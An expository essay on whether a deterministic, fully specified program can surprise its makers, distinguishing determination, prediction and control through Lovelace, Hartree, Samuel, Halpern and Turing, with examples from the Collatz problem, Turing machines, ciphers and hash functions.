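# Whether a fully specified program can surprise its makers

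## What "determined", "predictable" and "controlled" mean for a program

A computer program is a list of instructions that people write and a machine carries out exactly, one after another. Many writers have concluded from this that a programmed machine can do only what its makers put into it, and so cannot surprise them. Ada Lovelace gave this no-surprises view its best-known form in 1843, writing about a calculating engine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Opponents agree that the instructions determine everything the machine will do, but deny that anyone therefore knows what it will do. Philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers have all taken up the argument, which matters in practice because it concerns whether people who completely specify a machine also know and control what it does.

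Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three words. A program's behaviour is determined if rules fix it, predictable if somebody can say beforehand what it will be, and controlled if somebody can make it what they want. Even a three-line program can be determined without being predictable.

### Code, input and state

A program's code is the text of its instructions. Its input is the data the machine receives from outside, such as a number a user types, a file, or the time on a clock. The state is everything the machine has stored at a given moment, including its place in the instructions. A program is deterministic if the same code, input and starting state always produce the same steps and result. It is fully specified if its code and input together fix every step the machine takes.

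Apparent exceptions often come from unrecorded input. A card game that deals a different hand each evening takes a number from a clock or a physical source of noise, and anyone who records that number and supplies it again will get the same hand.

The standard model of a deterministic program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in a paper of 1936–7. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) describes it as having a finite number of states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. A finite table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of state and scanned symbol, so the current state and scanned symbol completely determine the next step. Turing contrasted these automatic machines with "choice machines", whose next state depends on the decision of an outside operator.

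One of De Mol's examples is a machine with two states. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and switches to the second, where it prints 1, moves right and switches back. On a blank tape it prints 0101 and so on endlessly. Anyone who reads the table can tell at once that the millionth square will hold a 1, so the no-surprises view is plainly correct for this machine.

Turing also designed a universal machine, which can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes. Its tape holds a coded description of the other machine, and it follows that machine's rules step by step. Ordinary computers work the same way, with one piece of hardware running any program loaded onto it. So an engineer who understands every circuit in a computer knows very little about what it will do next week, when it may be running a program that nobody has written yet.

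The Turing machine model assumes unlimited tape and time. De Mol points out that some functions a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A result is computable if a finite set of rules eventually leads to it, even if the answer comes too late to be useful.

### Triple it and add one

A short program starts with a positive whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it; if it is odd, the program triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps. Starting from 26 it takes ten steps, and from 28 it takes eighteen.

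Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1. It begins with 82, 41, 124, 62 and 31, then rises unevenly to a peak of 9,232 at step 77. No starting number below 100 reaches a higher peak, according to a table in *7x±1* (2018). A child can carry out every step, but someone who has read the rule and done no arithmetic has no reason to expect 9,232, or to expect 27 to behave so differently from its neighbours. A survey of the problem, *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021), finds "no simple relation between the input value n and the iterates", where the iterates are the numbers that follow n. There are still patterns, however, and *Some Observations on the 3x+1 Problem* counts 350 starting numbers up to 1,000 that share the peak of 9,232 because their paths merge on the way up.

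Nobody knows whether every starting number reaches 1. The claim that they all do is called the Collatz conjecture, after Lothar Collatz, who introduced the problem in 1937. Nobody has found an exception, which would either climb forever or enter a loop that leaves out 1. Barina (2025) reported in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* that every starting number up to 2^71 reaches 1. By 7 November 2026, the limit on his project page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, was about 2^71.02, or roughly 2.4 × 10^21. A modern graphics processor can check a trillion starting numbers in about five seconds with his method, but infinitely many remain unchecked.

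A proof of the Collatz conjecture would have to cover every starting number at once, and Angeltveit (2026) writes in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* that a proof "appears to be out of reach with current techniques". The conjecture was still unproved later that year. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, includes it, and a November preprint, *Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation* (2026), offers further conjectures as steps towards a proof.

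### Who predicts, and what

In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil insists on clearly distinguishing determinism from predictability, and notes that a deterministic system may still be unpredictable in the long run. Determinism is a property of the machine alone, while predictability also depends on what information and how much time the person making the prediction has.

The French mathematician Laplace, whom Svozil quotes, treated "determined" and "predictable" as the same thing. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and was vast enough to analyse all these data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a being. The makers of a program are closer to having Laplace's data than any physicist is. Forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather go wrong because nobody can measure the starting state exactly, whereas a program's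 starting state is recorded to the last digit. Even with a complete record, though, the makers may lack the capacity to analyse it.

A prediction about a program is a correct statement of what it will do, reached before the program does it. Running a copy on a faster machine counts as prediction, and so does a mathematical proof. Whether the person predicting can read the code makes a great difference. Svozil describes an observer who faces a black box and sees only strings of zeros and ones on a screen; a theory of the box succeeds if it generates the same strings. The user of a program whose code is secret is in this position. Suppose the user types 26, 27 and 28 and gets back only the step counts 10, 111 and 18. The rule would be hard to guess from these outputs, and a guess that fitted all three could still fail at 29. Someone with the code can work out the count for 29 on paper. A user's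 surprise is therefore poor evidence that the makers didn't know what the program would do. Much of the argument about surprising machines goes wrong by treating prediction from the outputs and prediction from the code as the same thing.

It matters, too, what the prediction is about. It may concern the exact outcome for one input, or it may concern a general property of the program. One might expect the general property to be the easier target, since it asks for less detail, and sometimes it is. Take any starting number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and write it as 4a + 1. It is odd, so the next number is 12a + 4; two halvings then give 3a + 1, which is smaller than the number at the start. These few symbols settle, for a quarter of all whole numbers, that the sequence drops below its starting point within three steps, and nobody has to run anything. (The number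 27 leaves a remainder of 3, so the argument does not touch it.)

In other cases, the exact outcome for a particular input is easy to predict, but a general property of the program is unknown. For example, 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together, so the program halves it ten times and stops. Elsenhans reports an algorithm that can check starting numbers of a billion decimal digits on a standard PC, but nobody knows whether all starting numbers end at 1. So the claim that "nobody can predict this program" is vague unless its author specifies which fact about the program nobody can predict.

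Many of the general facts people care about are behavioural properties, which concern what a program computes rather than how its text is written. The number of lines in a program, which anyone can count, is a property of its text. Programs with different texts can share a behavioural property. For example, some mathematicians define the Collatz rule so that each tripling and the halving that must follow it count as one step. *Seeing the Forest in the Tree* reports that 27 needs 70 steps under that definition and 111 under the plain one. Both versions still end at 1 for exactly the same starting numbers. Whether a given Turing machine will ever print a 0 is also a question about behaviour, and Turing proved it undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every machine.

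### What a program should do

A fully specified program need not come with any statement of its purpose. Such a statement is a requirement, and it is separate from the code. (Engineers often call it "the specification", which invites confusion with the complete specification of steps that the code itself provides.)

A machine can follow its table exactly and still not do what its programmer intended, as De Mol's machine for adding two numbers shows. Its tape represents a number n by a row of n + 1 marks, so 3 + 4 begins as four marks, a gap and five marks. The machine erases the leftmost mark, fills the gap with a new one, returns to the left end and erases one more. Eight marks remain, which stand for 7. If the programmer forgets the last erasure and has the machine halt one step early, nine marks remain, which stand for 8. This machine is as deterministic as the correct one and follows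 its table just as exactly. Its table looks wrong only to someone who knows that the machine is meant to add two numbers and how rows of marks represent numbers, and the table contains neither piece of information.

Programmers call it a bug when a program departs from what its makers intended. A requirement leaves most of the steps open, since many different tables would add correctly. The makers may have the full code and the full requirement without knowing whether the code meets the requirement. For example, the triple-and-add-one program might be required to stop whatever the starting number. That requirement is clear, but nobody knows whether the program meets it.

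### From specification to control

Control is the power to make a machine's behaviour meet one's requirements, and to change or stop the machine when it does not. It differs from prediction, since astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot prevent it. Prediction does help with control, because people who know what an action will bring about can choose their actions better, and Svozil pairs prediction with manipulation in describing the old ambition of the natural sciences.

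The thought that makers must be in control of a machine they have fully specified can be laid out as an inference in five steps:

1. The code and the input fix every step the machine takes.
2. So someone could, in principle, work out the outcome.
3. So the makers can work it out in time.
4. So the makers do know it.
5. So the makers control the machine.

Step 1 holds for any fully specified program by definition, and each later step adds a further condition. With 27 as the input, step 3 holds for anyone who has ten minutes, but step 4 holds only for people who have spent them doing the calculation. If the question is whether the program stops for every starting number, even step 2 is in doubt, because nobody has a method for working out the answer and one may not exist. Someone who knows that 27 leads to 9,232 still cannot keep the sequence below 1,000 without changing the rule, so step 4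 does not guarantee step 5.

The positions in the dispute differ over which steps of the chain hold. The no-surprises view requires every step through step 4. Turing disputed step 4, replying that knowing a set of rules does not mean having worked out all their consequences. The objection to step 2 comes from computability theory, which shows that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. Those who study processes that can be followed only by running them accept step 2 but dispute step 3. The history of software bugs is further evidence against step 4, since the makers believed they knew what their code would do. Defenders of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement, answer that makers can secure steps 3 and 4 if they write their programs with the proof in mind. People who agree about all the other steps may still disagree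 about step 5, since some hold that nobody controls what they cannot predict, and others that reliable means of limiting and stopping a machine are enough.

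## The case that a machine returns only what was put into it

Defenders of the no-surprises view often say that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. This can mean two things. The source claim is that every output of a program originates in the code and input that people supplied. The knowledge claim is that the makers therefore know what the output will be. The source claim can be true when the knowledge claim is false. For example, someone who has written the triple-and-add-one program but not worked through it from 27 does not know what it will output. In the five-step inference from specification to control, the source claim belongs with step 1, and the knowledge claim is step 4. The best-known defenders of the view argued hard for the source claim, but it is much less clear that any of them believed the knowledge claim.

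### Lovelace on originating

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, Babbage's design for a general calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom did. In 1843 she published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, her translation of an article by L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, with long notes of her own. Her famous sentences come from Note G, part of which The American Scholar reprinted about 2020. She first warned that people tend to overrate a new subject, and then to undervalue it when they find they have gone too far. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow analysis, meaning mathematical derivation, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its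 job was to help in "making available what we are already acquainted with".

Lovelace probably did not mean that last phrase as the knowledge claim, though it sounds like it, because an engine that printed only results its users already had would be useless. Her Note A suggests a different meaning. It compares the engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add. A person had to work out the first few numbers of a table and set them on its seven columns, and the machine then extended the table. For the squares it needed only the numbers one and two. Starting from 0, it would add 1, then 3, then 5, raising the amount by two each time, to get 1, 4, 9 and so on. The Analytical Engine would need less preparation. Its users had to know which operations to order and in what sequence, but Lovelace saw no need for them to have carried out those operations themselves. She added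 that the cards for a formula, once made, would serve for an infinite number of particular cases.

She also acknowledged that a few fundamental relations must lead to others, in combinations "unlimited in variety and extent" for anyone who carries the deductions far enough. If someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form the engine could work on, she wrote, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". So the things "we are already acquainted with" are most plausibly the relations people start from, and the engine would make their consequences available. Unlike a mathematician who suspects a theorem before anyone has derived it, the engine could not supply a new starting point.

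Lovelace also conceded that, even if the mechanism never erred, people could make mistakes and "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought such mistakes less likely when people had to work out only the operations and not the numerical results as well. Someone who knew every result in advance would notice a wrong order before the engine ran. She wrote that the engine would give "complete control" over the handling of symbols, but this concerns how faithfully it would carry out orders, and people can have such control without foreseeing the result.

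### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

The physicist Douglas Hartree, who helped introduce electronic computers in Britain, reached the same position before he had read Lovelace. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain". As *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts, he insisted that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators. He repeated the argument in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, this time quoting Lovelace in support, and he seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work.

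In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves quotes the 1949 passage at length. Hartree worried that the phrase would lead ordinary readers to suppose that a machine could "think for itself". In fact, he wrote, "all the thinking has to be done beforehand". The designer does part of it, and whoever prepares the instructions for a particular problem does the rest. The machine follows those instructions exactly, even when they involve what he called the faculty of "judgment". He presumably meant instructions that make the next step depend on an earlier result. The triple-and-add-one program has one of these, which tests whether each number is even or odd and selects the next action accordingly. Nobody needs to know the result of the test at step 77, but a person wrote the test and both of the actions that may follow it.

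Hartree was therefore describing a division of labour in which people think and machines work things out. This is a form of the source claim, and it allows that the operator may not know the answer. Hartree almost certainly accepted that, because he valued computers for their speed, which would be of little use to someone who already had the results. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* describes him as prizing their unprecedented speed and wanting to use them in physics, logistics, energy and warfare.

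He also limited his claim to the machines of his day. He wrote that it might be possible to build equipment that thought for itself, or that acquired something like a conditioned reflex, which could serve as a basis for learning. He called this "a stimulating and exciting question", but said the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this property.

Gonçalves argues that this caveat was part of a running dispute between Hartree and Turing. On 7 November 1946 *The Daily Telegraph* reported interviews with both men about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Turing foresaw a time, possibly within 30 years, when asking the machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. Hartree said the machine would always demand a great deal of thought from its operator and could never completely replace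 the human brain. He also said that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

Turing replied in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He agreed that machines do only what people instruct them to do, in the sense that a machine that did anything else would have made a mistake. He added that people had so far used machines only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but he asked whether they must always do so. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he proposed to get one by letting the machine alter its own instructions. Hartree's remark about machines "constructed or projected" can be read as a reply to this lecture. Turing answered the remark in 1950, in a paper that devotes about a quarter of its length to learning machines.

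Gonçalves goes further and suggests that Hartree's challenge helped turn Turing towards learning, because the surviving record shows Turing discussing machine intelligence from 1945 but machine learning only from November 1946. The timing is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it. Turing also wrote about learning to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby in a letter dated to about the same month, and he could have had the idea earlier without writing it down. The exchange does show that both men accepted that existing machines return only what was put into them, and that both saw learning as what might change this.

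### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel of IBM did not think that machine learning overturned the view that a machine returns only what was put into it. His paper *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that improved its play. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about automatic machines, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in the journal *Science*. Samuel's answer, subtitled "A Refutation", appeared in the same journal on 16 September 1960.

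In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It does not work by magic, it has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the occasional malfunction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* prints the same sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle, which shows that Samuel was disagreeing with Wiener.

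Samuel also argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". His argument depends mainly on the subsidiary intentions. Suppose that a programmer gives a checkers program the aim of winning, a way of scoring positions, and a rule for looking several moves ahead and choosing the move that leads to the best score. After a few games an opponent might notice that the program tends to exchange pieces when it is ahead. The programmer never wrote "exchange pieces when ahead" and may never have thought of it, but the habit follows from the aim, the scoring and the search that the programmer did write.

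The same explanation covers a program that learns. Suppose the scoring adds up several features of a position, each multiplied by a weight, and a further rule adjusts the weights after every game. After a thousand games, the weights may be numbers that nobody chose. The program has changed how it plays, but it did so by following a rule that a person wrote. If the program also had a rule for revising that rule, the programmer would have to write that one too. Hartree had thought that a machine able to learn might deserve to be called thinking for itself, but Samuel thought it would still be carrying out somebody's instructions.

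Samuel's source claim requires only that each move follow from rules and data that people supplied. It can therefore be true even when a program beats its author with moves the author could not have found. The programmer supplies rules rather than a fixed amount of playing strength, so the program can become the stronger player. A person can write a rule for comparing two positions in an afternoon but cannot apply it to a million positions before the next move. The machine can, and it plays better because it repeats the rule on that scale. The defeat does count against the knowledge claim, since an author who could foresee the program's every reply would avoid its traps.

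For the argument to hold, "put in" has to cover everything that follows from what people wrote. In that sense, whoever wrote down the axioms of geometry put in every theorem, including those that took another two thousand years to prove. With a learning program, it is also less clear who put in what the machine returns. The program's final weights depend on the games it has played, and so partly on the moves of opponents whom the programmer may never have met. A defender of the argument can count those moves as input, but then the program's play traces back to people in general, and the programmer gets less of the credit.

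Samuel ended the passage by writing that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". Few readers will choose magic, but many philosophers and scientists would accept a version of the second option, and they could add that a person, too, returns only what heredity and experience put in. If they were right, machines would still return only what was put into them, but this would no longer distinguish them from people. Samuel's case against a genie in the machine is therefore strong, but his contrast between machines and people is weaker because it depends on a view of the will that his opponents need not share.

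Samuel held to his view for at least two more decades. In March 1981 he commented on an essay from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been much calmer about automation. Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) remarked that computers had since become far more complex, "but the conclusion is still valid". He seems to have added this endorsement deliberately, since a version filed a day earlier under the title of Wiener's essay, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted the sentence without it. By agreeing with Wiener, he accepted that programs contain their makers' mistakes. This implies that makers do not know everything their programs will do, since they would otherwise have removed the mistakes.

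### Halpern's defence

The writer Mark Halpern applied this argument to a later generation of machines in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006). He wrote that machine intelligence "is really in the past", not in the present or the future, as others argued. In his view, when a machine does something clever, it is because someone earlier found a way to preserve a piece of intelligent action in an artefact. He imagines a man who owns the only copy of the first table of sines, the ratios used in trigonometry. The man knows no mathematics, but he can sell the correct sine of any angle. Customers who have never heard of the table take him for a genius, although the person who compiled it did the mathematics.

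Halpern was answering, among others, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had argued in 1961 that the programmer cannot take all the credit when a system reveals structures he had not recognised or anticipated. Halpern refused to give the rest of the credit to the machine. He replied that anyone who insists on crediting a whole system has to include every logician and mathematician back to the Babylonians. This is the broadest form of the source claim, and it answers Minsky without requiring that anyone foresaw the result. However, it fits the table of sines better than it fits a game-playing program, because someone had worked out every entry in the table before the man sold it, whereas nobody has worked out the program's next move before the machine does.

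In his later essay in The American Scholar, Halpern returned to Lovelace's words and drew two claims from them: a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and it can do *all* that we know how to order. He thought people had neglected the second claim, which explains why computers keep achieving things that look like thought. As people learn to write exact instructions for more tasks, machines perform more of them.

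Halpern is also the most explicit of these writers about what designers do not know. He wrote that a designer who puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does may be unable to foresee how it will handle a particular situation. Observers, and sometimes even the amazed designer, may then suppose that the robot is deciding for itself. Halpern thinks they are mistaken, because the robot is still executing programmed steps. He added that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which is "not necessarily what we want them to do". He therefore holds the programmer or the commander who sent the robot out responsible for any harm, even if the result horrifies them.

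His argument is weakest where he discusses programs that learn to recognise cats from thousands of example pictures. He concedes that nobody knows what such a program looks for, and that it might be a single pixel that happens to be lit in every cat picture it was given. He expects that once researchers find out, everyone will regard the program as ordinary software. He may be right, but the programmers did not know how to order a machine to recognise a cat, only how to order it to adjust itself until it succeeded. Lovelace's sentence remains true of them only if "know how to order" includes knowing how to start a process that finds the method, and someone can know that while knowing very little about what the process will find.

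### Where the knowledge claim came from

Lovelace, Hartree, Samuel and Halpern did not claim, in the passages that made them the standard defenders of this view, that makers know what their programs will do. Lovelace and Halpern nearly denied it. Hartree's uses for computers depended on its being false, and Samuel's subsidiary intentions allow for results that no programmer had thought of.

The knowledge claim owes much of its prominence to Turing, who opposed it. In 1950 he named the argument "Lady Lovelace's objection" and, as Jardine recounts in *A Point of View*, an essay for the BBC, treated it as equivalent to saying that computers can never take us by surprise. He replied to that version by arguing that knowing a set of rules is not the same as knowing their consequences. Jardine sides with Lovelace, arguing that machines still do only what people have asked of them. Turing could agree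 with that and still be surprised by his computer, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Halpern complains that Turing never refuted Lovelace, and he is right that Turing left the source claim unrefuted.

Wiener complained in 1960 that some people went further and took "nothing can come out that was not put in" as an assurance that machines would stay under human control, which is step 5 of the inference. Samuel's reply defends the slogan, but even if a machine has no will of its own, its makers may still be unable to stop it in time.

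At a contest in Boston in 1991, ten judges typed messages to hidden correspondents and tried to tell the computer programs from the people. One program played a child of about eight, and its subject was school. Halpern reports that when a judge asked whether it had any questions for him, it replied that machines can only do what we have the skill to tell them to do. The judge ignored this and asked whether it wanted to hear about his time in second grade. The programmer had presumably stored this version of Lovelace's remark among the program's replies, but could not have known that the program would give it in answer to that question.

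## Turing's reply that knowing the rules is not knowing their consequences

Turing aimed his reply at the claim that makers know what their programs will output. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he answered nine objections to the idea that machines might think, and Lady Lovelace's was the sixth. He began by agreeing with Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that a machine could learn or think for itself. But he thought the Analytical Engine might have had that ability anyway. It was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. He wrote that this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and that they had no obligation "to claim all that could be claimed".

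### From novelty to surprise

Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that there is nothing new under the sun, and that nobody can be certain their original work was not the growth of a "seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of following well-known principles. He claimed only that this would parry the objection "for a moment". The same doubt applies to people and machines, but the reply does not show that either can produce something new.

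Turing preferred the version of the objection that says a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly. People can argue indefinitely about what counts as new, but someone who expected one result and got another can report it. The new wording also changed the subject, since a surprise shows that a person did not know what was coming without showing where the result came from. From this point on, Turing disputed the claim that a program's makers know what it will do, and did not address the claim that whatever it does comes from them.

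"Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing wrote. Sometimes he did not do enough calculation to decide what to expect. More often he did a calculation, but in a "hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks". He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit and carry on without checking. By the time he ran the experiment he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him. His example concerns wiring, but the same thing happens to a programmer who assumes that a stored number is still zero when an earlier instruction has changed it.

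A more careful engineer might have fewer surprises, but care takes time, and people build computers to save time. Turing expected to be criticised for carelessness, joking that his admissions laid him open to lectures on his "vicious ways". In his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), he estimated that the Automatic Computing Engine would do the work of about 10,000 people calculating by hand. At that rate, one person working every day would need about 27 years to check a single day's run. To avoid all surprises, an engineer would have to find a shortcut or stop using the machine.

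Turing also expected critics to say that the surprise came from the observer and was no credit to the machine. But regardless of who or what deserves the credit, Turing had not known the result beforehand.

### Logical omniscience

Turing attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy that he believed philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to. They assume that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". Turing granted that this assumption is often very useful, but he said people too easily forget that it is false. They then conclude that there is no virtue in merely working out consequences from data and general principles, which is what computers do.

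Philosophers later gave this assumption an exact form in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Its foundational text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that Hintikka interpreted knowledge using possible worlds, the different ways things could be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with the person's information. In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. There may also be a dog in the yard, but it never barks. Two worlds fit what Zoe has heard, one with a dog and one without. Both contain a hen, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

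This definition has the surprising result that people know everything their knowledge entails, which logicians call logical omniscience. Suppose Zoe knows statement A, and A entails statement B, meaning that B is true in every world where A is true. Since A is true in every world compatible with her information, B is too, so by the definition she knows B. This holds however long it takes to get from A to B, and even if Zoe has never thought about B. She also knows every truth of logic and arithmetic, since these are true in all possible worlds.

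On this definition, someone who has just read the triple-and-add-one rule would already know that the sequence from 27 peaks at 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is either true in every world or false in every world, so everyone would also already know whether it is true, though mathematicians have been looking for the answer since 1937.

The simplest principle of this kind is that anyone who knows one thing also knows whatever it entails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* notes that it has obvious counterexamples. Anything a person knows entails every theorem of logic, including complicated ones that the person may not believe or even understand.

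The principle fails even if it says only that people know the obvious consequences of what they know. Each step from 27 is obvious to anyone who can do arithmetic, so someone who knew every obvious consequence would know that 82 comes next, then that 41 follows, and so on to 9,232 and down to 1. But a person still has to work through the steps, and however fast that person works, some consequences will take more steps than there is time for.

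The definition does capture how much a body of information determines. A programmer with the code and the input has information that rules out every output except one. In that sense the programmer "knows" the output before running the program, but this kind of knowledge doesn't prevent surprise. The no-surprises view seems obvious when people move from one sense of "know" to the other without noticing. Steps 1 and 2 of the five-step inference concern what the code determines, whereas step 4 concerns what the makers have worked out.

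### The Manchester program

Later in the same paper, Turing described a program he had written for the computer at Manchester University, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing had just suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for learning to predict a machine by observing it. He wrote that he would "defy anyone to learn from these replies sufficient about the programme" to predict its reply to any number they had not yet tried.

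The obvious method is to try every number. There are 10^16 numbers of sixteen decimal digits, counting those that begin with zeros, so at two seconds each this would take 2 × 10^16 seconds, or about 630 million years. In a thousand years an observer could try about 16 billion of them, or one in every 630,000. But having many possible inputs is not enough to make a program hard to predict. A program that merely reversed the digits of its input would have just as many, and an observer could work out its rule from two or three replies. Turing's program must also have produced replies in which nobody could find a pattern.

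Nobody now knows how Turing's program worked. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, suggest that it imitated a cipher machine. After the war Turing was a consultant for GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and he and his colleague Max Newman had the Manchester engineers include special facilities for work on codes. To show how such a program could encrypt a message, Copeland and Proudfoot turn "I LUV U" into 35 binary digits, pad these out to 48, and feed them to the program in three blocks of sixteen. If Turing's "figures" were binary digits, however, there would be only 65,536 possible inputs, and an observer could try them all in about 36 hours, leaving nothing to predict. His thousand years make much more sense if he meant decimal digits.

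The program's size also limits what it could be. Turing put the Manchester machine's total storage at about 165,000 binary digits. If the 1,000 units his program used were also binary digits, he could have written at most 2^1000 programs in that space, a number 302 digits long. An observer with unlimited computing power could list them all, run each one on the numbers already tried, and discard every program that gave a different reply. One sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 binary digits of information, so a few dozen replies would probably eliminate nearly all the wrong programs. The replies may therefore contain enough information for a logically omniscient observer to identify the program and meet Turing's challenge, although no real observer could extract it.

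Turing's challenge is only for someone who sees the program's replies but not its code. Turing wrote the program, so he could have worked out any reply by following its instructions by hand, or by running it for two seconds on a copy of the machine. The program therefore shows that it can be practically impossible to predict new replies from earlier ones, but it is no evidence that an author can't predict them from the code.

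Turing used the program for a different purpose, which was to answer people who argued that human beings cannot be machines because no laws govern their behaviour. He replied that failing to find such laws does not show that there are none, and the program was his example of laws that observers would miss. He had already made the same point at Manchester on 27 October 1949, in a discussion where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. According to the notes of the meeting, which Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing replied that it would be impossible to find the program inserted into "quite a simple machine", and that people were in the same position with regard to the brain. As Copeland and Proudfoot point out, Turing knew his program's specification, so other people's failure to find it could not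 show that it didn't exist.

### Ciphers and hash functions

Modern cryptography relies on programs that behave like Turing's. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001, scrambles a message in blocks of 128 bits using a secret key. The cipher is deterministic, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. The shortest permitted key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and no published attack on the full cipher does much better than trying them one by one. Turing kept his whole program secret, but the cipher's designers published theirs and rely only on the secrecy of the key, which is a short piece of the program's input.

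A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of digits, which people use as a fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the message. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 binary digits. Anyone can read its code, and an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprint of a short message in a few millionths of a second. But changing one letter of the message changes about half the digits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without doing the calculation.

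Working in the other direction is much harder. The best known method for finding a message whose fingerprint begins with forty zeros is to try one message after another, which takes about a trillion attempts on average. Bitcoin miners earn money from searches of this kind. They have the complete code and can predict its output for any message, but they cannot say which message will give the output they want. A person can therefore understand every step of a program and run it at will, yet still be unable to answer a simple question about it.

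Nobody has proved that these functions are as unpredictable as they seem. People trust them because many experts have looked for patterns and failed, and such trust has been wrong before. Copeland and Proudfoot recall that the German military's Enigma cipher machine was reputed in Germany to be almost unbreakable. Polish codebreakers were regularly reading the German army's Enigma messages from 1933, and by 1938 they were decrypting about three-quarters of those they intercepted. Turing, who later worked on breaking Enigma himself, knew this history well. His 1950 challenge was a confident bet, made without proof by someone who knew how codebreakers work.

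### Teaching a machine

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing said that people at first intended to treat computers "as slaves", giving them only jobs in which the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time".

One such job in the lecture is finding the reciprocal of a number a, meaning 1 divided by a, without using division. The machine starts with a guess u, works out u × (1 − a × u), and adds the result to u to get a better guess. If a is 3 and the first guess is 0.3, the next guesses are 0.33 and 0.3333. The error, 1 − a × u, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, because each round squares it. The machine repeats this until the error is small enough. Turing stressed that the stopping point depends partly on the machine's own results, and not on data that the programmer has. The programmer therefore may not know how many rounds there will be or what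 digits will come out, but can prove that the guesses converge on the reciprocal whenever the first error lies between −1 and 1. Someone can therefore understand the process "in principle" without foreseeing its result.

Turing's alternative was a machine that alters its own instructions. After it had run for some time, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might even get the results its users had first wanted, but much more efficiently. Turing said the users would then have to admit that nobody had foreseen its progress when they put the original instructions in. He compared the machine to a pupil who learns a great deal from a teacher and adds even more through his own work. The machine would still have obeyed its instructions, because they permitted every change, but its users would no longer have the understanding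 in principle that they had of the reciprocal.

By 1950 Turing also had a practical reason to want machines that could learn. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write a program able to pass as human in conversation, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment signals that would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success, so most of what he wrote about learning machines was expectation.

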